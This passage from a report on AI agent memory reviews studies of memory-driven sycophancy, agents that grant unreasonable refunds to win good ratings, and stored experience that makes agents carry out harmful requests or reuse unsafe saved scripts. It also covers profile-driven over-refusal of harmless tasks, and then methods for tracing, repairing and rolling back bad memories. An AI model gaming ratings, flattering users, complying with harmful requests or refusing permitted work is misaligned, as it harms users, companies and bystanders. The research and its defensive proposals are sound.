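Jain and colleagues gave the models a profile. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents choose what to save. In one task, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a method of cataloguing everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

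The benchmark has 1,600 tasks of this kind. The researchers ran them with 16 models in two open-source agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. After a first conversation of five turns, they cleared everything except the agent's notes and asked three neutral questions. A language model judged whether the answers sided with the user's claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it further. The failure rate is the average across these four measures:

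| | Claim not saved | Claim saved |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| Older models from four developers | 47.3% | 75.9% |
| Newest models from the same developers | 16.8% | 40.8% |
| Questions on a different subject, all models | 17.8% | 43.4% |

The newest models failed much less often than the older ones. Mao and colleagues emphasise that saving a claim multiplied the newest models' failure rate by 2.4, compared with 1.6 for the older models. But the failure rate rose by fewer percentage points in the newest models (24.0, compared with 28.6), so their larger multiple mostly reflects a lower starting rate.

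Saving the claim may not have caused the whole difference, because an agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. The gap was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task, so differences between tasks can't explain it, though other differences between runs might.

The wording of the notes probably matters too. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a stable preference or a fact. In 25.0%, the note no longer attributed the claim to the user. Later answers were most likely to agree with the claim when the agent had overstated it in the note.

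Some of the failures are debatable. In a quarter of the tasks, the user presented the claim as a method for future work, so an agent that followed it was arguably doing what the user asked.

### Why PersistBench's failure rates are so high

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher failure rates. It tested 18 models by giving them a list of memories about a user, followed by a question. In 200 cases, the memories included beliefs or personal traits that should not have affected the answer. In another 200, they included details from an unrelated part of the user's life. The median model failed 97.8% of the cases with beliefs or traits and 53% of the cases with unrelated details.

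These are not estimates of how often an ordinary conversation goes wrong. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted a case as a failure if any of the three answers was bad. If each answer independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

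This comes to about 97.8% with *p* = 0.72 and about 53% with *p* = 0.22. The typical failure rate for a single answer could therefore be much lower than the headline figures, especially for unrelated details.

GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the belief cases, and Gemini 3 Pro failed all of them. Removing the memories reduced sycophancy substantially, so memory caused a good part of it.

In their study of saved notes, Mao and colleagues took half of their 100 original claims from PersistBench, whose cases had already been selected for being difficult. The two studies are therefore not fully independent.

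### An agent that learned to give refunds

Approval can also mislead an agent that learns from its own past work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that stored its experiences and the ratings it received. Its behaviour stayed stable until about round 60, shortly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, at the company's expense. The same gap between approval and real interests affected GPT-4o, but here it arose without any training.

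The researchers also wrote 40 histories by hand, in each of which a questionable shortcut had worked well in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. Leading models took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. In one medical case, an agent whose reassuring replies had earned good feedback told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also from Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated this design with 11 newer models. For ten of them, the share of unsafe answers, averaged over the four fields, rose from 10–20% without the histories to 62.5–80% with them. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in either condition.

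Each field has only ten cases, so a single answer changes its score by ten points. The histories were also designed to encourage the shortcut, so the results show that most models can be misled this way, but not how often it would happen in an office.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Experience can make an agent less safe even if nobody has rewarded a bad action. Shao and colleagues let a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on ordinary software problems and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before it had any stored experience and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

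A separate team found the same pattern more widely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models that had stored experience only from harmless tasks, and all seven became more likely to carry out harmful requests. To check whether longer prompts were to blame, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that five of the agents carried out:

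| Model | No experience | Stored experience | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The extra instructions had little effect, so the content of the experience must have caused most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because records of successful work show an agent how to complete tasks but never when to stop. After 200 successful orders, for instance, the purchasing agent would have plenty of examples of ordering and perhaps none of refusing. If Ben asked it to split a large order in two so that neither half needed Ana's approval, the examples in its memory would favour doing so.

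Part of the effect comes from the agent becoming more competent. Sometimes it had previously failed to carry out a harmful task only because it got the format wrong, and it then learned the right format from experience. This explained 38.9% of the cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from a safe response to an unsafe one on household tasks.

What an agent learns from earlier tasks can also lead it to do harm when a later request is innocent. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of malicious and harmless tasks and let them save reusable procedures. In one task, a user asked for a script that sent private settings files to an outside address and told the agent to save it as the standard method. In a later session, the agent used the script for an innocent request. It handled the same request safely when it didn't have the saved script. All 21 combinations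 of agent and learning method that the researchers tested saved unsafe procedures, and 15 carried the harm into the later session.

The two studies measured different risks. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, unsafe procedures that agents had saved harmed people whose requests were harmless. Zhao and colleagues tested how agents with only harmless experience responded to harmful requests. Such experience seems to make an agent more willing to comply, including with requests it should refuse.

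### What personalisation gets right

An agent that ignored what it knew about people would make different mistakes, such as overlooking Ben's peanut allergy when ordering lunch or sending long emails to someone who wanted short ones. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI argued that no single default personality could suit 500 million people and promised users more control over how ChatGPT behaves.

Personal information can also make a model's advice more independent of the user's view. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) distinguishes emotional support from accepting the user's view of a situation. Personalisation made models more supportive in every setting. It also made them more independent in open-ended personal advice, but not in moral judgements, and in debates it made them give way more easily. When giving advice,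 the models may have found grounds for disagreement in the user's personal details, as a human adviser could.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested seven memory systems and found that memory often made models more sycophantic when they should have relied on evidence. But on questions where personal information was relevant, the small model Qwen3-8B was 55.33% accurate with the memory system A-Mem, up from 45.67% when it was given the full conversation.

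Adapting to users can also make an agent either more or less safe. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless memories about a user sometimes led a model to treat a harmful request as well-intentioned. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), models tended to refuse harmful tasks more often when given a short description of the user, but several also refused harmless tasks more often. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks with no description, 38.1% with a general one, and 46.0% when the description also mentioned a mental health condition. People who disclose such a condition could therefore get less help with ordinary tasks.

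### Separating tastes from facts

Ana is the authority on how long she likes her emails to be, but not on whether Brightwell will still deliver on time in three years. One remedy is to store these as different kinds of note:

| Kind of note | Example | How the agent should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | "Ana likes short emails" | Follow it when writing for her |
| Personal fact | "Ben is allergic to peanuts" | Act on it whenever food is involved |
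| Opinion | "Ana said in November that a three-year contract was a great idea" | Keep her name on it, and don't count it as evidence |
| Claim about the world | "Ana says Harlow is always late" | Check the delivery records before relying on it |

The agent also needs to know where a preference applies. In the decluttering example, cataloguing every object is reasonable for the user's own attic but poor general advice for a client.

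Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that made similar distinctions. The most successful set told the model to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It balanced avoiding failures and using helpful memories better than the researchers' other guidelines, whether hand-written or automatically generated, except those that simply favoured one goal over the other. Because it combined several rules, the test does not show how much of its success came from separating beliefs from facts.

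Simply retrieving fewer memories worked much less well. A strict similarity threshold cut failures in the belief cases from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the agent lost almost all the benefit of having a memory.

Another option is to stop the agent from saving the claim. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, a strong instruction not to save such claims reduced the share that MiniMax-M3 saved in Hermes-Agent from 22.8% to 14.2%. The failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as when the agent had saved nothing. Saving fewer claims would explain only about 3 of those 6 points, even if each avoided note had lowered the failure rate by the full 32.5 points found across all models. The instruction probably also helped by making the remaining notes more cautious, since fewer overstated the user's claim.

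Telling the model to treat every note as unverified reduced failures further, to 27.8% on questions about the same subject. The researchers did not measure how much useful personalisation this removed. An agent that doubted Ben's allergy could do more harm than one that accepted Ana's opinion of Harlow.

Warnings are less reliable when an agent has learned a bad shortcut from its past work. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, which lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%. Results with newer models varied widely. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Gemini 3 Pro's average rate fell from 77.5% to 37.5% after a safety reminder, while Seed-OSS-36B's rose from 77.5% to 82.5%.

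Storing examples of refusals helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but it also made agents refuse more legitimate requests. Checking each saved procedure looks more promising. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, one model looked for unsafe steps when the agent saved a procedure, and another tried to remove them. The system also ranked risky procedures lower in later searches and retired those that had led to harm. With OpenClaw, this cut harm in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also became less successful at its ordinary work in those sessions. A version that tested each repair on harmless tasks kept success within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent and still reduced harm by 16 points.

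## How can people inspect, correct and undo what an agent has learned?

On 15 July, Denby, which sells toner to Ana's office, phones to ask why the orders have stopped. Ana never told any agent to stop ordering from Denby. She has to find out what the agents' memory contains about toner, how it got there, and what else has gone wrong as a result.

### Finding where the mistake came from

The agents share a file named suppliers.txt, and its history has two versions:

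| Date | Saved by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | A session of the purchasing agent | "Printer paper: Harlow. Toner: Denby." |
| 3 June | A session of the requests agent | "All office supplies: Brightwell." |

The June version was wrong from the start, because Ana had written only about printer paper. She needs the file's provenance and the transcript of the 3 June session to establish that. She couldn't tell from the history alone whether the agent had misread her or followed someone else's instruction.

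Claude Managed Agents keeps a history of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each change to a memory adds a version that records the type of change and its source, such as a user, a program or an agent's session. If an agent made the change, the version identifies the session but not the person who started it, so Ana would have to look up that person separately.

### What deletion leaves behind

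By 15 July, the line about Brightwell had affected much more than one file:

| Date | What followed from the line | Wrong? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | "Supplies: Brightwell" in the text loaded at the start of every session | Yes | Rewrite it |
| 17 June | A saved procedure for ordering toner from Brightwell | Yes | Retire it |
| 24 June | A monthly toner order with Brightwell | Yes | Cancel it |
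| 26 June | Six cartridges delivered, two of them since opened | Yes | Return four |
| 8 July | Ten boxes of paper ordered from Brightwell | No | None |

Deleting the line from suppliers.txt would not fix any of this. The purchasing agent would still load "Supplies: Brightwell" at the start of its next session and could order more toner from Brightwell. Ding and colleagues note that a deleted fact can also remain in search indexes, cached prompts and other agents' memories.

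*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to repair memory entries derived from a bad one. The system first withdraws all of them, then rebuilds what it can from sources that are still valid and checks the results before making them available again. On two benchmarks, exposure to invalidated memories was 69.8% to 94.3% with systems that did not repair derived entries, and zero with MEMOREPAIR. It recovered more than 91% as many valid replacements as repairing everything would have, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

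Finding zero exposed entries is unsurprising when the system has a complete record of which entries came from which, because it can then withdraw every affected one. Real records have gaps: for example, if a system records 95% of derivations and the gaps are independent, it can trace a chain of four steps only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

Without such a record, Ana's company could reconstruct part of it. Managed Agents logs the files an agent reads and writes, so someone could list every session that opened suppliers.txt after 3 June and check what each one did next. The list would be too long, because an agent can open the file without relying on it, or use the wrong line and still place a correct order, as happened with the paper order of 8 July.

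*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested whether a system can rebuild only the downstream entries that need repair. It used a language model to identify which sources each entry materially depends on. This method repaired 97% to 100% of the stale entries while rebuilding 6.0 entries per test episode, compared with 10.8 for a method that rebuilt everything downstream. Wrong answers on follow-up questions fell from about 0.5 per episode without repair to 0.05 or fewer. The tests used a controlled setting where fixed rules governed the memory, so it would probably be harder to tell which entries need repair in an office's looser notes.

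### Restoring a file and undoing an order

Ana could restore the January version of suppliers.txt to bring back Denby, but that would also bring back the outdated entry for Harlow. She needs to combine the two versions: "Printer paper: Brightwell since 3 June, Harlow before that. Toner: Denby." An old version can fix the mistake but be out of date about everything else. Restoring the whole store to 2 June would be worse, because it would discard six weeks of correct notes.

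Managed Agents has no restore command, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. Someone has to retrieve the old text and write it back, which suits Ana because she wants only half of it. The service can reject her edit if an agent has changed the file since she read it. The service keeps each version for 30 days, and recent versions of a live memory for longer. The January text has probably survived because the file has changed only once, but it might have been lost if agents had rewritten the file every night. A company that wants a longer history has to export the versions.

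Correcting an agent's memory doesn't reverse the orders and payments it has already made, so those need a separate repair. *MemTX* (2026) describes a memory system that handles memories and actions differently. When someone revokes a wrong belief, the system quarantines the summaries derived from it, marks reversible actions to be undone, and logs the irreversible ones. In Ana's office, it would flag the monthly order for cancellation and record the two opened cartridges as a loss.

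MemTX only logs that an action needs compensating, so a person or another program still has to phone Brightwell. It also classifies each tool in advance as reversible or not, but whether an action can be undone may change over time. An order that Ana can cancel on Monday may be out for delivery by Tuesday.

An agent restored to an earlier state may repeat actions it has already taken. Ding and colleagues describe research in which restored agents wrote slightly different requests from the ones they had already sent, and outside services treated these as new. If the harness returned the purchasing agent to its state on the morning of 24 June, the agent might order the toner again. The remedy is to keep a separate log of completed outside actions and have the restored agent read the old result from it instead of sending a new request.

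### Testing the repair

Ana should test the repair on a copy of the store, with real purchases switched off. Four requests would cover most of what could have gone wrong:

| Request | Correct result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| "Order toner" | Denby | The mistake has gone |
| "Order ten boxes of printer paper" | Brightwell | The repair kept what was right |
| "Who supplied our paper in April?" | Harlow | The history survived |
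| "Order envelopes" | The agent asks which supplier to use | The broad rule has gone |

The company can then add these requests to its monthly tests as regression tests, which show whether old faults have returned. It should also run them after any overnight job that rewrites the memory, since a rewrite could turn "printer paper" back into "office supplies".

### Running the agent without its memory

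The tests above show whether one repair worked, but not whether the memory as a whole is worth having. To find that out, the company needs a memory-off control, which is a copy of the agent with no stored notes that runs on the same model, harness and tools and gets the same requests. If the agent orders toner from Brightwell and the control asks which supplier to use, the memory caused the mistake. If both order from Brightwell, the fault is probably in the instructions or a tool.

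Suppose the company repeats 100 past requests both ways, with these invented results:

| | Right without memory | Wrong without memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with memory** | 74 | 14 |
| **Wrong with memory** | 6 | 6 |

The agent gets 88 requests right with its memory and 80 without. Memory fixes 14 requests but causes errors on six others, and someone should read those six first because they point to bad notes. The eight-point gain is uncertain, since a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about one time in nine even if memory made no difference.

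Several experiments in earlier sections found that some agents did worse with a memory than without one, so the control without memory is needed. Ding and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which learning is a net benefit only if the system can identify and reverse the particular update that later caused a failure. This seems too strict as a definition, because an agent could do far better with its memory than without it even if nobody could undo any of its notes. The ability to reverse an update still matters because it limits how long a failure lasts.

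ChatGPT users can roughly gauge how memory affects a response by comparing it with one from an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat. The comparison is imprecise because, according to OpenAI, that setting also turns off custom instructions and plugins.

### Controls that would have helped in June

If suppliers.txt had been read-only for the requests agent, the agent could have proposed the new line but not added it. Managed Agents lets a developer attach up to eight stores to a session and make any of them read-only. An office could keep its supplier list in a read-only store and give agents a second store for proposals. A person or a trusted program would then copy approved changes into the supplier list. The developer has to build this review process. Anthropic also warns that outsiders can plant false memories that agents trust in later sessions, which is another reason to limit what agents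 can write.

Separate stores for each user limit how many people a wrong note can affect, and they would keep Ben's wish for heavier paper from changing what everyone else gets. They would not have prevented this mistake, because the whole office needs the supplier list. But a fact copied into ten people's stores has to be corrected ten times.

A reviewer who compared the proposed line with Ana's message would have caught the mistake, but one who saw only "All office supplies: Brightwell" might well have approved it.

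### What two products let people change

ChatGPT gives most of its memory controls to the user, while Managed Agents gives them to the operator, the company that builds or runs the agent.

| | ChatGPT's memory | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|
| **See** | A summary, saved memories, and some of the sources behind a reply | The full text of every memory |
| **Edit** | Correct the summary or a saved memory, or tell ChatGPT what is wrong | Change any memory directly |
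| **Delete** | Remove the memory, the chat, and any file or app connection that holds the information | Delete the memory, then redact its old versions |
| **History** | Version history for saved memories on some plans | Every change, with who made it, for at least 30 days |

ChatGPT's summary is convenient, but OpenAI says that it may omit details ChatGPT can still use, and that the sources listed under a reply may not include everything that shaped the reply. Users therefore can't be sure that what ChatGPT has learned is correct just because they find no error in the summary.

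Deletion is also easy to misunderstand. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it, and deleting that memory doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

The Claude chat assistant now works similarly. In the older version of its memory, deleting a conversation also deleted what Claude had learned from it. In the current version, according to Anthropic, the memories stay until the user deletes them. This helps businesses that automatically delete old chats, because their staff keep the memories, but people who delete a conversation to make Claude forget it now have to delete the memories too.

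On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, owners can't view or edit an individual's memories in the product, although the organisation's data exports include them. The system doesn't log members' edits. Restricting owners' access protects Ben's privacy, but if his assistant had a wrong memory, an owner could only ask him to fix it or else turn off memory for the whole organisation, which permanently deletes everyone's memories.

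Keeping a complete history can conflict with a person's request to have their information deleted. Suppose Ben leaves the company and asks it to delete the note about his peanut allergy. Deleting the note from a Managed Agents store leaves the text in earlier versions. The operator can redact those versions, which removes the text but keeps the record of who changed the note and when. Someone also has to find any other stored text that names Ben, such as the lunch-ordering procedure.

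With the file-based memory tool described earlier, any history, approval or redaction is the developer's job.

### What researchers have studied

In their survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues recorded which stages of memory each work dealt with. A work could count towards several:

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing them | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how they were used | 88 | 20% |
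| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

Researchers have therefore worked much more on storing and retrieving memories than on deleting them or recovering from bad ones. The survey doesn't cover the whole field, but its search was designed to find work on deletion and recovery, so the method probably doesn't explain the imbalance. The gap has begun to narrow. The share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though rollback alone was still below 10%.

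Even the figure of 27 combines very different tasks. Restoring a line in suppliers.txt is much easier than undoing a half-finished order, and some payments can't be reversed at all.

Ding and colleagues also state that none of the works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took. That seems too sweeping unless "corrupted" has a narrow meaning, because their survey discusses MEMOREPAIR, which measured both after sources became invalid. MEMOREPAIR's results come from benchmarks, so they don't show how long a real office would need to recover.

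### The Stability and Safety Governed Memory framework

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, combine several of these controls in one design. Software between the agent and its memory would do four things:

- check each new note against a set of protected core facts, and reject it if it contradicts them
- filter out notes that come from untrusted sources or have gone too long without use
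- limit retrieval to notes that the user or agent has permission to see
- keep an editable memory alongside a permanent log of the original observations, and regularly correct the memory against the log

They also offer a proof that the last step limits drift, the gradual distortion of notes through rewriting. Suppose each rewrite adds an error of at most *ε*. After *T* rewrites without correction, the total error could reach *T* × *ε*. If the system corrects the memory after every *N* rewrites, the total stays below about *N* × *ε*, plus any error the correction leaves behind. With nightly rewrites and a weekly correction, the limit after 200 nights would be about 7*ε* instead of 200*ε*.

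The proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small error, however long the agent has been running. Making corrections this reliable is the hardest part in practice, because a model that misread Ana's message in June could misread it again when it checks the log in July.

Lam and colleagues propose the framework but report no experiments. They leave three predictions for others to test: that the checks will limit drift, that access limits will reduce leaks without making agents less useful, and that checking will slow down writing. Evidence from other systems supports some of the parts. In the Pokémon example, a model corrected a wrong note by comparing it with transcripts. But that doesn't show how well the four parts would work together.

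The check on new notes could also block real changes. If "Toner: Denby" had been a core fact on 3 June, the check would have rejected "All office supplies: Brightwell". But if "Printer paper: Harlow" had also been a core fact, the check would have rejected the correct note about Brightwell. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of a user who moves house, and say that telling drift from a legitimate update is an unsolved problem.

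### When review is worth the trouble

People could make that distinction, but they have limited time. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation. At that rate, a user who had to approve every entry would review 24 automatic ones for each one they had asked for.

A simple calculation can show which entries deserve the attention. Let *p* be the chance that a note is wrong, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *L* the time lost if nobody does, and *r* the time needed for the review. Review saves time if

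*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Suppose 2% of notes are wrong, a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and each review takes 30 seconds. A wrong note about a supplier might waste five hours of the office's time, so reviewing one saves 0.02 × 0.7 × 300 = 4.2 minutes on average. A wrong note about how Ana signs her emails might waste two minutes, so reviewing it saves less than two seconds on average. The office should review the supplier note and let the agent save the signature note without review.

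*c* will probably fall as the number of reviews rises. One participant in the *PersonaMail* study checked the assistant's answers less carefully each time. Someone who has to review 40 notes every afternoon may soon approve them all without reading them.

Approval also slows learning. If a manager reviewed notes only on Fridays, the agents would keep ordering paper from Harlow for days after Ana had told them to stop. For important changes, asking the person who gave the instruction would be quicker. On 3 June, the requests agent could have replied, "I'll use Brightwell for all office supplies from now on. Is that right?" Ana would have answered, "No, just paper," and Denby would have kept its toner orders.
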